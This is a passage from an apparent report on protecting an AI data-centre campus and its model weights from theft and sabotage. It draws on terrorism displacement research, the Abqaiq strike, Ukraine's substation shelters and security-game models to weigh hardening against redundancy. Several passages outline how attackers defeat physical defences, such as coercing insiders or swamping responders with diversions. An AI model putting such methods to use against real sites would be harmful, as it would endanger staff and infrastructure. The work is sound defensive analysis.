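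The cost of limiting technicians to one visit a week depends on how often equipment fails. Suppose 20 racks a day need attention and technicians currently fix each one within a few hours. With weekly visits, a failed rack would wait three and a half days on average. About 70 racks, or 2.3% of the campus, would be idle at any time, at a cost of roughly $60 million a year, which is far more than the wages saved. This estimate assumes that the training software can work around the missing racks. A fault that halts a run across both halls can't wait for the weekly visit, so the owner would need an exception for urgent repairs, and an insider could cause such a fault in order to get in.

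The owner could manage more of the equipment remotely, but administrators would then need network access to machines that the design is meant to isolate. Robots that swap parts would avoid some visits but would introduce their own software, suppliers and maintenance staff. A less ambitious change, placing the pumps, valves and power controls outside the halls, avoids most of these problems. Technicians could then work on cooling and power every day without going near the weights, and the owner could limit the weekly visits to work on the racks.

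## How attackers have got round earlier designs

Attackers can watch builders at work, read about a site in the press or probe its fence, and then change their target, route, weapon or time of attack, or find someone new to help. Each change exploits an assumption the designers made, sometimes without realising it. The table gives an example of each kind of change. Designers seldom publish their assumptions, so most of the third column is inferred from what they built.

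| What changed | Where | What the designers had assumed | What the attackers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Embassies in the 1970s and 1980s | Attackers wanted to seize the building | Killed people instead |
| Route | Abqaiq oil plant, Saudi Arabia, 2019 | Attacks would come from Yemen, to the south | Sent drones and missiles in from the north |
| Weapon | Protected buildings in the UK | Bombs would stay below a certain size | Built larger bombs |
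| Timing | Bomb disposal in the UK | Teams would have enough warning and few incidents at once | Gave shorter warnings and caused more incidents at once than there were teams |
| Helper | Checkpoints in the UK | Someone with a pass, or who didn't fit the profile of a terrorist, was harmless | Forced innocent people to carry bombs |

The three UK cases involve the Provisional IRA, which fought for about 30 years to end British rule in Northern Ireland.

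A defence can be useful even if attackers adapt to it. If an attacker gives up on a site and goes elsewhere, the defence has protected that site. An attacker who keeps the same target but changes another part of the plan is a bigger problem for the site's owner.

### When attackers choose another target

The best-known evidence of displacement, the movement of attacks to less protected targets, comes from air travel. US airports began screening all passengers for weapons in January 1973. Hijackings of US airliners averaged about seven a year over the next decade, roughly a quarter of the rate in the five years before screening. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's catalogue of evaluated programmes, rates airport screening as "Promising" for reducing hijackings.

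Enders and Sandler (1993), in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, looked at whether other attacks had increased. They used quarterly data on transnational terrorism from 1968 to 1988, divided by type of attack. Their method, vector autoregression, predicts each type of attack from recent numbers of every type. They combined it with intervention analysis, which adds a variable for the policy. With only two types of attack, the equation for hijackings would look like this:

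*h*ₜ = *a* + *b h*ₜ₋₁ + *c k*ₜ₋₁ + *d P*ₜ + error

Here *h* is the number of hijackings in a quarter and *k* the number of kidnappings. *P* is 0 before airports install metal detectors and 1 afterwards, so *d* estimates their immediate effect. The long-run effect can be larger because fewer hijackings in one quarter also lower the prediction for the next. For example, if *d* were −6, *b* were 0.4 and kidnappings had no influence on hijackings, there would eventually be 10 fewer hijackings a quarter.

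After the detectors came into use, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, but kidnappings, other hostage-takings and assassinations rose. The University of Alabama's *For Terrorists, It's All About Resources* describes a one-for-one switch from hijackings to other complex attacks. In it, Enders explains that terrorist groups have limited resources and, much like businesses, switch to a similar activity when one becomes more expensive.

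Enders and Sandler found a comparable change at embassies. In the long run, fortifying them reduced the number of times attackers seized a building and held hostages, but increased assassinations. According to the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that attackers who bypassed protected buildings and attacked people may have caused fewer incidents but more human suffering. Counting attacks can therefore overstate how well a defence worked.

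The airport result is persuasive but not conclusive. The United States and Cuba agreed to act against hijackers in February 1973, only weeks after screening began, and many hijackers had been heading for Cuba. The effects of the agreement and the screening are hard to separate in quarterly data. The increase in kidnappings and assassinations might also have had causes unrelated to airports. Attacks on diplomats fell along with hijackings, so the detectors didn't push every attacker towards the next available target.

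Research on ordinary crime gives more reason to doubt that displacement is inevitable. Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, the approach behind the helmet fines that reduced motorcycle theft in West Germany. The 102 evaluations that allowed a check for displacement contained 574 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of the observations, while 27% showed the opposite, a fall in crime beyond the places or offences that the project had targeted. Where the studies allowed a comparison, the amount of crime that moved nearby tended to be smaller than the amount prevented.

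The 26% is a share of observations, not of criminals who went elsewhere. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, two reviewers judged whether each observation was consistent with displacement, and the results are a general guide. An evaluation that checked only the neighbouring streets would also miss a burglar who moved to another town. Still, the finding doesn't depend on one type of project. *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives* (Bowers, Johnson and colleagues, 2011) reviewed police operations in small areas and concluded that a spillover of benefits was more likely than displacement.

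Most of this evidence concerns opportunists, as the helmet case did. Spillover benefits probably occur partly because offenders don't know exactly where the new cameras or patrols end. An intelligence agency that wants a particular set of model weights can spend a year finding the limits of that coverage. It can't get the same weights from another company, so it will probably keep the same target and look for another way in. A review that measured only displacement to other targets might count the new security as a success.

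The crime research should apply better to vandals and opportunistic thieves at the fence of the example campus. A hostile state that wants to damage a country's AI industry, rather than stop one company, is more like the hijackers. It might respond to a well-protected campus by attacking another data centre nearby. The owner of the first campus would avoid a loss, but the country would gain little from that owner's spending.

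### When the target stays the same

RAND's *Breaching the Fortress Wall* (Jackson, Chalk and colleagues, 2007) examines how armed groups overcame technology meant to stop them. It covers Palestinian groups, Jemaah Islamiyah in Southeast Asia, the Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka and the Provisional IRA. It draws on published accounts and interviews, many with police and security officials. The study found that groups used four strategies, often in combination: they changed how they operated, changed their own technology, avoided the defence, or attacked it directly. Jemaah Islamiyah, for instance, used false documents at some borders and crossed others where there were no checks.

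Attackers often found that the easiest way past a guarded perimeter was to change how they operated. All four groups responded to profiling by sending people who didn't fit the profile. The IRA went furthest by forcing innocent people to carry its bombs, which also got round pass systems. A thief could use the same method against the example campus by threatening a technician's family. The technician would have a genuine pass, a clean record and no wish to help, so vetting would find nothing. The two-person rule would still help, as would a way for staff to report threats safely.

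Getting round defences with new weapons takes more effort and can lose an attacker support. Hamas and the IRA acquired or developed mortars, which could fire over walls and other barriers. The IRA also built larger bombs, which overwhelmed some defences but damaged the surrounding area, including the property of people whose support it wanted. RAND reports that the Tamil Tigers decided against larger bombs for this reason. A limit on bomb size in a design basis threat (DBT) may therefore reflect attackers' need for public support as much as their skill. An attacker who doesn't care about that support, such as the Nashville bomber, would not be restrained in the same way.

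The IRA used timing against bomb disposal teams. It gave less warning and combined real bombs with hoaxes so that there were more incidents than teams. RAND calls this an "n+1" attack, where *n* is the number of teams available.

A similar attack could delay the guards at the example campus. If a diversion at the far fence added 150 seconds to their response, alarms at the outer door and the hall door would both come too late. Their chance of interrupting an intruder on the route into the hall would fall from 0.995 to 0.5, even though the sensors and barriers worked as before. The owner could keep two guards back from any first alarm, but two might not be enough to stop four thieves.

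Adapting put a strain on these groups. One senior IRA member said that British technology had almost brought the organisation to a standstill. Police told the researchers that the burden was heaviest on the IRA's small cells in England, which had fewer people and resources than the organisation in Northern Ireland. Some of the IRA's successors went back to simpler methods because they couldn't carry out the more advanced ones. A defence can protect a site for months or years before attackers learn how to beat it.

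The study probably makes adaptation look more successful than it usually is, because it covers groups that survived long enough to adapt and, as the researchers acknowledge, a defence nobody has beaten may still be secret. They recommend a mixture of measures that defenders can adjust, because a fixed "fortress" leaves a country exposed once attackers breach it. For a data centre, this favours guards, patrol routes and movable barriers over concrete. But some equipment needs permanent protection, which an owner can't rebuild every time an attacker learns something.

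### Abqaiq

On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit Saudi Arabia's Abqaiq oil processing plant and the Khurais oilfield. The attack temporarily cut the country's crude oil production by more than half, according to *Saudi attack will prompt a rethink of air defences* (2019). Saudi Arabia had one of the world's largest military budgets and had spent decades buying air defences.

Most of those Saudi defences faced the direction of earlier attacks. According to the Washington Institute, a US think tank, Houthi rebels in Yemen launched 1,204 drones and 1,207 missiles and long-range rockets across the border between March 2015 and August 2019, or about 45 a month. This led Saudi Arabia to move many of its air defence forces to the southwest. The attack on Abqaiq came from the north, but overhead images examined by CSIS, another US think tank, showed that the Patriot missile batteries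 protecting the site appeared to face south.

The designers had good reason to point the batteries south, since nearly all the attacks had come from there. An attack in May 2019, when two drones launched from Iraq hit Saudi oil pumping stations, had warned of a threat from another direction. But one attack was weak evidence compared with more than 2,400 from the south, and turning the batteries would have left the south less protected. If each radar covers a third of the horizon, protecting all sides takes three times as many radars.

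The defences also didn't suit the attackers' weapons. An analyst told Defense News that the Saudi versions of Patriot were not meant for low-flying cruise missiles or small drones. The plant had short-range missiles and guns as well, but Arabian Aerospace's *Saudi refines security after drone attacks* describes them as old and unsuited to drones. CSIS estimates that even defenders who had seen the attack coming would have had no more than two minutes to identify the objects and respond. Turning the Patriots north might therefore have made little difference.

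How far the attack surprised Saudi Arabia is also disputed. *Did Saudi Arabia Know an Attack was Coming?* examines radar interference from Saudi air defences and suggests that a missile defence system pointing at Iran came on for the first time at a major refinery five days before the attack. If so, the government may have expected an attack from roughly the right direction and still lacked the means to stop it. But the interference can't show what the government knew, and a system at one refinery is weak evidence about the batteries at Abqaiq.

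The attacker's identity was also disputed. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but Saudi Arabia and the United States blamed Iran, which denied it. According to Arabian Aerospace, the Saudis had not proved that the weapons came from Iran. The direction of their final approach doesn't show where they were launched, because drones and cruise missiles can turn on the way.

Saudi Arabia then began rearranging its defences to cover every direction, an industry source said in Defense News' *How can Saudi Arabia secure its airspace?* (2019). That would deal with another attack from the north, but would not by itself improve the Patriots' chances against low-flying drones.

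### Ukraine's substations

Ukraine has the longest public record of a country hardening electrical equipment while another state keeps attacking it. In October 2022, Russia began mass strikes on the high-voltage substations of Ukrenergo, the state-owned national grid operator. The strikes caused a full blackout and power cuts throughout the winter. That December, the government ordered military and emergency specialists to develop standard protective structures, according to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system* (2025).

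The structures came in three levels. The first was sandbags and gabions, which are wire cages filled with stone or earth. Volodymyr Kudrytskyi, then head of Ukrenergo, said these were to protect against blast and debris from indirect hits, according to Ukrainian News' *Ukrenergo names 3 levels of protection of energy facilities from air strikes*. The second was a concrete shelter that could withstand a direct hit by an attack drone. The third was a much larger enclosure meant to stop individual missiles. Substations can cover dozens of hectares, so the two stronger levels were only for autotransformers, the large transformers that connect lines of different voltages and are especially hard to replace.

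The simplest measures seem to have worked. An expert quoted in Ukrinform's *Physical protection systems at energy facilities “performed effectively” on Friday* said that equipment behind gabions and similar barriers stayed intact when weapons landed at least 30–40 metres away. He didn't compare this with unprotected equipment, so the distance may explain part of the result.

The concrete shelters have performed better than might be expected. In Media Center Ukraine's *Second-level power grid protection in Ukraine shows 98% effectiveness* (2025), Oleksandr Kharchenko of the Energy Research Centre said that only one autotransformer had been lost at 74 protected facilities by 15 October 2025, after a direct hit by a heavy missile. A parliamentary commission also recorded only one case of a missile penetrating a finished shelter. Several transformers were lost in late 2024 at sites with unfinished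 shelters. Denys Shmyhal, the energy minister, told parliament that some shelters had survived as many as 20 drone hits, according to Ukrinform's *Second-level protection has proven its effectiveness at energy facilities*.

The 98% figure may overstate a shelter's chance of surviving an attack, because the 74 may include shelters that Russia never hit. If Russia had hit only 20, one loss would mean a survival rate of 95%. Most of the people who gave these figures had helped build the shelters or were responsible for them. The evidence shows that concrete can stop many drones, but it is too weak to predict how concrete would perform against heavier weapons.

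Shelters seem reasonably priced compared with shooting missiles down. RBC-Ukraine reported Shmyhal as saying that one shelter costs less than $3 million, about the same as a single Patriot missile. Ukrenergo's average of up to 120 million hryvnias per transformer is consistent with this. The government's Restoration Agency reportedly paid 200–500 million, and the commission judged its prices to be three to four times the market level. At $3 million each, shelters for the example campus's four transformers would cost $12 million, or about 0.1% of its capital cost.

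The large enclosures were a failure, at least up to late 2025. The agency signed 22 contracts for them worth 98.3 billion hryvnias in total, or about $106 million each. Work at most sites stopped in the summer of 2024 because foreign partners would not pay for so many before anyone had tested the design. By October 2025 none was finished. The agency's own accounts show at least 16 billion hryvnias spent on them, which might have paid for around 130 concrete shelters at Ukrenergo's average price.

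Russia used about 400 Shahed attack drones against energy sites in the whole heating season of 2022–23, but by late 2025 it was launching 400 in a single night, Kudrytskyi said. According to *How much Ukraine spends on protecting its energy system*, Russia also moved from trying to switch off the whole grid to destroying individual sites completely, and began hitting smaller substations belonging to railways and regional power companies. Kharchenko admitted that almost everyone had relaxed after an easier winter in which attacks achieved little.

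By October 2026 Russia had large numbers of jet-powered drones, which are faster and harder to shoot down. Substations around Kyiv had protection against drones but not ballistic missiles, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia turns to new tactics to destroy Ukraine’s energy grid this winter*. Russia was also more often hitting power lines, which engineers can't easily shield but can usually repair within 24 hours.

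In November, Ukrenergo reported that Russia had responded more directly to the shelters. Board member Ivan Yuryk said that the autotransformers were fairly well protected, so Russia was using cluster warheads to damage the smaller equipment around them (Katola, 2026, *Russia changes tactics against Ukraine's grid to drag out repairs*; UA.News, *Russia Has Changed Its Tactics in Attacks on Ukraine's Power Substations*). This equipment, which includes circuit breakers and relays, is spread over a wide area. Yuryk also said that crews could repair much of the damage from a strike in two or three hours if there were no further strikes (Focus, 2026, *Россия переходит к "ковровым" ударам*). Damage from the new attacks took far longer to repair. Mukhina (2026), in *Russia is trying to break Ukraine's power grid before winter*, reports that repeat strikes were also damaging equipment before crews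 had finished repairing it.

By late 2025, Ukrenergo had started building shelters for control equipment as well. But some parts of a substation can't be enclosed in concrete for technical reasons, Yaroslav Ponomarenko, who monitors military threats for the company, said in Novyny.LIVE's *Россия усилила удары по энергетике Украины* (2026). He also said that Ukraine didn't yet have enough weapons against jet-powered drones to guarantee protection.

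Yuryk's explanation is plausible, but Russia has not confirmed it. Russia might have attacked larger areas anyway once it had more drones. The change also may not have been a victory for Russia, because a grid with damaged switches and working transformers is probably easier to restore than one that has lost both. The shelters appear to have protected the equipment inside them, but the substation as a whole remained vulnerable.

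### When removing a feature doesn't help

Attackers can also adapt to feature removal. Ukraine has tried to reduce its dependence on large power stations by building small generators in many places. Olena Pavlenko, president of the energy think tank DiXi Group, told the Kyiv Independent that jet-powered drones cost less than missiles and could destroy more of these small generators. A generator too small to justify the price of a missile can still be worth attacking with a drone. Ukraine has built much less small-scale generation than planned, and Kudrytskyi calls the programme a failure, so this is only a partial test of the idea.

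Several sites can also share a dependency that their owners pay little attention to. On 7 November 2026, President Zelenskyy said that Ukraine was generating more electricity than it used, but damaged substations and lines were still causing shortages, according to Outlook India's *Russia's Target Is More Than Electricity*. The article adds that spare power in the west couldn't make up for shortages in the east because the connecting grid had too little capacity. Extra power stations are of little use to a city if all their lines pass through the same damaged substations. Amazon's customers in the Gulf had a similar problem when Iran attacked several availability zones in one region.

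Reliance on a shared supplier can slow repairs after an attack. Few companies make high-voltage equipment, so Ukraine's grid operator, Ukrenergo, has to wait a long time for orders. Power lines may be quick to repair while steel is available, but Russian strikes have shut down Ukraine's steel industry, and the steel company Metinvest warned that stocks for rebuilding pylons would gradually run out.

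The same could happen to the spare transformers that looked like good value for the example campus. Suppose ten owners save money by sharing a store of three spares, and the manufacturer can deliver a new transformer every four months. After a single accident, the owner only has to wait for a spare to arrive by lorry. If an attacker destroys one transformer at each site, three owners get spares immediately and the last of the other seven waits 28 months. The campus would lose about $3 billion if one of its two halls were idle for that long.

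A shared control system can undo the benefit of duplicate equipment within a site. The campus needs three cooling blocks, and the suggested design has four. If each block is out of action 2% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will be out about 0.23% of the time. If one control system runs all four and is itself out of action 0.5% of the time, the cooling will fall short about 0.73% of the time, mostly because of the control system. A fifth block would reduce this only to about 0.51%. Separate control systems would help more, provided that the same administrator password doesn't give access to them all.

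Having more blocks gives even less protection against an intruder who can take over the shared system. He can stop all of them with one command, so the owner would also lose the two-thirds of the cooling that he hoped to keep after losing two blocks.

Measures against theft can push attackers towards people. If the campus has no network link fast enough to carry the weights, a thief has more reason to go after the encrypted drives used to move them, or the staff who handle those drives. A smaller staff is less likely to include a spy already, but an attacker can study each person more closely. An intelligence agency with the $10 million budget of RAND's OC4 category could spend $50,000 on each of 200 employees, or $250,000 on each of 40. An owner who cuts the number of people with access should therefore spend some of the savings on protecting those who remain, including from threats against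 their families.

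## Dividing the budget between hardening and removing features

An owner with a limited budget has to decide which walls, nets, spare transformers and second sites to buy. The choice is harder than for fire or flood protection because an attacker can look at what the owner has bought before deciding where to strike. A common formula for ranking security spending doesn't account for the attacker's ability to adapt in this way.

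### Why the usual risk formula misleads

The formula is

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the chance that someone attempts a given attack, vulnerability is the chance that the attempt succeeds, and consequence is the loss if it does. *Assessing Cyberbiosecurity Vulnerabilities and Infrastructure Resilience* explains that US homeland security agencies think about risk in these terms partly because they have little data on past attacks. An owner who uses the formula multiplies the three for each possible attack and spends first on defending against the attack with the largest product.

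Cox (2008) argues in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* that the formula's numbers are subjective, that the risks of separate targets don't simply add up, and that ranking risks doesn't show which purchases would reduce them most. Cox adds that the formula ignores correlations between its terms, which can reverse a ranking.

For example, suppose the owner of the example campus would lose 100 points if a hall were attacked during a large training run, which occupies it for half the year, and nothing if it were attacked while idle. Attackers know this, so the chance of a successful attack is 20% in the busy half and zero in the other. Multiplying the average chance (10%) by the average loss (50) gives 5 points per half-year, but the true average is 10. For the outdoor plant, a steady 10% chance and a steady loss of 80 give 8. Multiplying the averages therefore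 ranks the plant first, although the hall is the greater risk.

The threat term causes the most trouble because it depends on what the attacker chooses to do. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) describes a hypothetical case in which experts rank five attacks by likelihood and the attacker knows the ranking. He avoids the top two because the defender may be ready for them, and the bottom two because they look too difficult. He picks the middle one, so the attacks the experts thought most likely never happen.

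An attacker can make the ranking wrong without seeing it. In another of their examples, he can attack city A with a 30% chance of success or city B with a 60% chance, and success would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 100,000 in one city or to 200,000 in each. Under the standard analysis, the defender expects an attack on B and spends everything there. Even if the defender's estimates are accurate, this is a mistake when the attacker can find out beforehand whether the attack on B would work, because he will turn to A in the 40% of cases where it wouldn't. Defending B alone would then save 540,000 lives on average, while defending both would save 576,000.

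Records of past attacks can also mislead. Brown and Cox invent a record in which 46% of type A attacks succeeded and only 11% of type B, which seems to justify more defences against A. But elite attackers made most of the type A attempts, and ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts. Elite attackers succeeded 50% of the time with A and 91% with B, while ordinary attackers succeeded 5% of the time with A and 10% with B. Stronger defences against A would push both groups towards B, which works better for them.

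Barry Ezell, who defends the formula, objected that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove the alternatives would work at full scale. Brown and Cox replied in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* (2011) that analysts can't consider knowledge they lack, and that one small example is enough to disprove a general claim. They are right about the logic, though their examples can't show how often the formula leads to bad decisions in practice.

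### Letting the attacker choose second

Cox prefers models in which the defender predicts the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence whose best response does the least harm. Game theorists call this a Stackelberg game. A leader commits to a plan, and a follower sees it and responds. In the simplest version, the attacker wants exactly what the defender wants to avoid. If defence *d* leaves attack *i* with a success chance *p*ᵢ(*d*) and a loss *L*ᵢ(*d*), the defender chooses *d* to make this as small as possible:

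the largest *p*ᵢ(*d*) × *L*ᵢ(*d*) over all attacks *i*

The calculation still includes vulnerability and consequence, but no longer includes threat. Planners don't have to estimate how likely each attack is, because the attacker's choice follows from the other two numbers.

The leader's plan can include random choices. Suppose one patrol has to cover the north and south sides of the campus, and the owner would lose 80 points from an attack on the north side while it is unwatched, or 40 from one on the south. If the patrol always stays in the north, the attacker goes south and the owner loses 40. If it divides its time equally, the attacker goes north and the expected loss is still 40. If it spends a randomly chosen two-thirds of its time in the north, the expected loss is 26.7 on either side. Someone who has watched the site for months may work out the odds but still can't tell where the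 patrol will be tonight. *Learning Attacker's Bounded Rationality Model in Security Games* (2021) makes this point about such schedules.

*Deployed ARMOR Protection*, by Pita, Jain and colleagues, reports that police at Los Angeles International Airport began using this method in August 2007. They had too few officers to watch every road and terminal, and attackers could have learned a fixed schedule. A program called ARMOR chose where to put vehicle checkpoints and, from that November, where to send dog teams. It gave more weight to places where an attack would do more harm, and it allowed for several types of attacker. Officers could override the schedule, and the program warned them if their changes weakened it too much.

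The program's effect is hard to measure because attacks on airports are rare. *AI for Social Impact* (2020) reports that police seized significantly more firearms and drugs after they began using ARMOR. Smugglers may have found the checkpoints harder to avoid, but other changes in policing could also explain the increase. Similar programs later scheduled US air marshals and Coast Guard patrols, according to *Human-Agent Decision-making* (2016).

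An owner can randomise patrols and searches, but walls and substations stay where they are for years, so it is safer to assume that an attacker knows about them.

### The halls or a second site

Suppose the owner of the example campus can afford only one of two equally priced projects. The first hardens the halls, which cuts the chance of successful sabotage inside them from 0.6 to 0.1. The second moves half the computing to a second site, which halves the loss from each successful act of sabotage. The numbers in the table are invented. The 0.6 applies before the owner adds the kind of sensors and barriers that did well in the interruption model.

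| Attack | Chance × loss | No change | Halls hardened | Second site, no weights | Second site with weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall sabotage | 0.6 × 100 | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 |
| Outdoor plant | 0.5 × 80 | 40 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Off-site power | 0.4 × 60 | 24 | 24 | 12 | 12 |
| Theft of weights | 0.2 × 100 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 36 |
| What the attacker picks | | 60 | 40 | 30 | 36 |

Hardening the halls cuts the expected loss from sabotage there by 50 points, but the owner's overall expected loss falls by only 20 because the attacker moves to the outdoor plant. Even impregnable halls would leave the overall expected loss at 40. The owner has overspent, since reducing the chance that hall sabotage succeeds to 0.4 would have had the same result as reducing it to 0.1.

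The second site does better because it weakens all three kinds of sabotage at once. However, if it works on the same models, it probably needs the weights too, which gives a thief two places to try. The chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.8², or 0.36, which makes theft the worst case at 36. The second site still beats hardening, but by four points instead of ten.

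The risk formula would have led planners to harden the halls instead. Suppose experts assess the unprotected campus and give hall sabotage a 70% chance of being the next attack and the others 10% each. If they keep those chances fixed, they will predict a loss of 15.4 points with hardened halls and 26.2 with a second site that holds no weights. Their forecast was reasonable for the unprotected campus, but hardening the halls would change the chances of each attack.

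Owners might try to avoid the extra theft risk by dividing the weights between the sites. *Data survivability vs. security in information systems* (Levitin, Hausken and colleagues, 2012) studies data split into separately stored blocks, all of which a user needs. If each site held half the model, a thief would have to succeed at both, and the expected loss from theft would fall to 4. But sabotage at either site would then stop the whole model, so the expected loss from hall sabotage would return to 60, and the second site would do nothing to reduce it.

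### When each approach does better

Hardening a single target can only reduce the expected loss to that of the next-worst attack, whereas the second site halves every sabotage loss. Leaving theft aside, the second site therefore reduces the expected loss more if the next-worst attack is more than half as bad as the worst, and here it is two-thirds as bad.

The result would reverse if the chance of a successful attack on the outdoor plant were 0.2 instead of 0.5. Hardening the halls would then leave a worst case of 24, while the second site would still leave 30. Hardening is the better choice when that chance is below 0.375, or below 0.45 if the second site holds the weights. In general, hardening is better when one route is much riskier than the rest. It is also the only choice when the owner can't give up the feature, for example because the developer's training methods need all the chips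 close together.

The comparison is unfair to hardening in one respect, because it spends all the money on the halls. Suppose cutting an attack's chance of success by 0.1 costs the same anywhere, and the budget buys a total reduction of 0.5. The owner's best split reduces the chance to about 0.27 at the halls and 0.33 at the outdoor plant, which leaves 26.7 points at each. Hardening is then better than the second site. But outdoor plant is harder to armour than a hall, and if the same reduction costs more than 1.6 times as much there, the second site is again the better option.

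Some hardening also works against many attacks. Guards who halved the success chance of every attack inside the fence would leave a worst case of 30, matching the second site without requiring another copy of the weights. A measure's value depends mostly on how many of the attacker's good options it weakens, whether it counts as hardening or removal.

Economists have studied this as a choice between protecting targets individually and "overarching" protection, such as intelligence or emergency response, which covers many targets at once. *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) applies a model of this choice to critical assets in Wisconsin, and in some cases the model's allocation was substantially better than the historical one. *Individual versus overarching protection and attack of assets* (Hausken, 2014) finds that a defender generally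 prefers both layers if the attacker must breach both. This supports keeping some protection at the halls even when the fence and guards are good.

Duplicated equipment also needs protection. *Protection vs. redundancy in homogeneous parallel systems* (Levitin and Hausken, 2008) models a defender who divides one budget between adding units and protecting them. If the campus had to share its guards with the second site, and the chance of successful hall sabotage rose from 0.6 to 0.8 at each, the expected loss would be 0.8 × 50 = 40, and the second site would be no better than hardening the halls.

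Assuming equal prices also makes the second site look better than it is. By the earlier estimates, building one hall elsewhere would cost at least $128 million a year, while a store of spare transformers and pumps would cost $25 million once. If the spares halved the loss from an attack on the outdoor plant, and the owner also hardened the halls, the worst case would be off-site power, at 24, which is better than under either original project. The halls would need hardening only to 0.24, so some of the money could go on the spares. For many owners, the sensible division is probably to harden the rooms they can enclose and make the outdoor equipment quicker to replace.

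### Protection that makes matters worse

In the table, the attacker's gain equals the owner's loss, so extra protection can't make the worst case worse. *Choosing What to Protect* (Bier, 2005) drops that assumption and finds that an owner can make one asset "too secure", because attackers then turn to something the owner values more.

Suppose a rival state values stolen weights at 400 points, while the owner would lose only 100 from the theft, and the rival otherwise shares the owner's valuations. Theft is worth 0.2 × 400 = 80 to the rival and hall sabotage only 60, so the rival steals and the owner's expected loss is 20. If the owner then halves the chance of theft, the rival switches to sabotage and the expected loss rises to 60. The owner therefore has reason to protect the halls at the same time, but still needs to protect the weights, particularly since a theft may harm the public far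 more than it harms the owner.

The same thing can happen between companies. In Bier's model, owners who decide separately spend too much, because each benefits from sending the attacker to somebody else. A single defender of all the sites would spend less and be better off. If there were enough similar targets, that defender would stop hardening them individually and instead try to make attacks on any of them harder to carry out, for instance through better intelligence. The argument fits Europe's thousands of substations better than a handful of very large AI sites, where an attacker has few equally good alternatives.

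Insurance could make owners' security spending better or worse. Bier suggests that an insurer covering many buildings would have less reason than a single owner to pay for measures that merely move attacks next door. Brown and Cox argue that US terrorism insurance weakens owners' incentive to make their infrastructure more resilient. Owners could easily buy both too many barriers and too few spares.

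Attackers may also decide not to attack. If the attacker on the campus had another use for his resources worth 35 points, he would still attack the outdoor plant of hardened halls, because that attack is worth 40. He would not attack the second site, where an attack is worth only 30. If that site held the weights, stealing them would be worth 36, just enough to justify an attempt. A small improvement in security can therefore be enough to deter an attacker near his threshold, though the owner will rarely know where that threshold is.

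### Attackers who know less or choose badly

Real attackers may not know what the owner has built. An attacker unaware of the hardening would still attack the halls, with an expected loss of only 10. But hardening the halls would be better than the second site without weights only if more than a third of attackers were unaware of the hardening.

Attackers may also calculate badly or not at all. If they picked among the four attacks at random, the average expected loss would be 23.5 with hardened halls and 20.5 with the second site, or 24.5 if the second site held the weights. Against an attacker determined to get into the halls whatever the odds, hardening would be better, with an expected loss of 10 compared with 30 for the second site. *Human-Agent Decision-making* reports experiments in which defenders did better when their models allowed for attackers' limited rationality, so assuming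 a perfectly calculating attacker is a cautious starting point that owners can improve on.

*An Adversarial-Risk-Analysis Approach to Counterterrorist Online Surveillance* describes a related method, adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models its uncertainty about the attacker instead of assuming that each side knows the other's payoffs and probabilities. The campus owner might assume that half of attackers are well informed, 30% always target the halls and 20% choose at random. The expected loss would then be 27.7 with hardened halls and 28.1 with the second site, which is close enough that the owner could choose on price.

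Another simplification, that the attacker chooses a single target, favours the second site. This is the usual assumption in security games, according to *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (2026). Iran and Ukraine both hit several data centres within days. If more than a third of successful saboteurs could disable both sites, the expected loss from hall sabotage would exceed 40, and the second site would be a worse choice than hardening the halls.

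### What to publish and what to hide

In Bier's basic model, it is better for the defender to announce its defences than to keep them secret. A defender who moves first and openly can choose the same defences it would have chosen in secret, so it does at least as well, and it may also steer the attacker towards a less harmful attack.

Bier lists several exceptions. Air marshals can't be on every flight, so they are more useful if nobody knows which flights have them. Secrecy and decoys also help when the attacker doesn't know where the valuable things are. If a thief can make only one attempt and can't tell which of two sites holds the weights, his chance of success falls from 0.2 to 0.1. In *Redundancy vs. Protection vs. False Targets for Systems Under Attack*, Levitin and Hausken (2009) treat false targets as a third use for the same budget, alongside duplication and protection. Finally,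 some hackers enjoy breaking into well-defended systems, so advertising the defences could attract them.

The campus owner could announce that it has spares and a second site, because an attacker who knows this has less to gain. It should keep patrol times secret, along with which racks hold the model weights. Hiding a large wall is seldom worth the effort when thousands of builders have seen it.

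### Deciding with uncertain numbers

Brown and Cox cite research by the psychologist Philip Tetlock as showing that experts' forecasts of what other nations and political leaders will do are slightly worse than random guesses. Even if that overstates their inaccuracy, it is a good reason to avoid estimating the threat term. The other numbers are also uncertain, but an owner can time how long a team with power tools takes to get through a door, or ask a manufacturer how long a transformer takes to arrive.

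For the guesses that remain, Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which means choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss across the whole range of plausible values. If each success chance in the table could be 25% higher or lower, the largest expected loss would be 50 with hardened halls, 37.5 with the second site, and about 44 if that site held the weights. The rule still favours the second site. But if the true chance were 25% higher for the halls and 25% lower for the outdoor plant, the expected loss would be 30 with hardening and 37.5 with the second site, so the ranking could be wrong.

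Other conclusions don't depend on the exact figures. If the owner has overestimated every success chance by the same factor, hardening and the second site without weights still rank in the same order. A well-informed attacker can still choose the next-best attack, however strong the halls are. A second site with its own copy of the weights gives thieves another chance unless one of the sites is completely secure against theft.

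The owner can also work out which guesses are worth researching further. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it can't change a decision. On the campus, a better estimate for off-site power wouldn't help the owner choose between the two projects, because the second site is the better choice whatever that chance is. A better estimate for the outdoor plant could change the choice, so the owner should pay to test that first.

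## Testing the design and revising it

The owner of the example campus needs to know how easily saboteurs could disable the outdoor plant to choose sensibly between stronger halls and a second site. Engineers can work out part of this from drawings, but testers have to find out the rest by attacking a sample wall and, later, the finished site.

| Check | What it can find | What it tends to miss |
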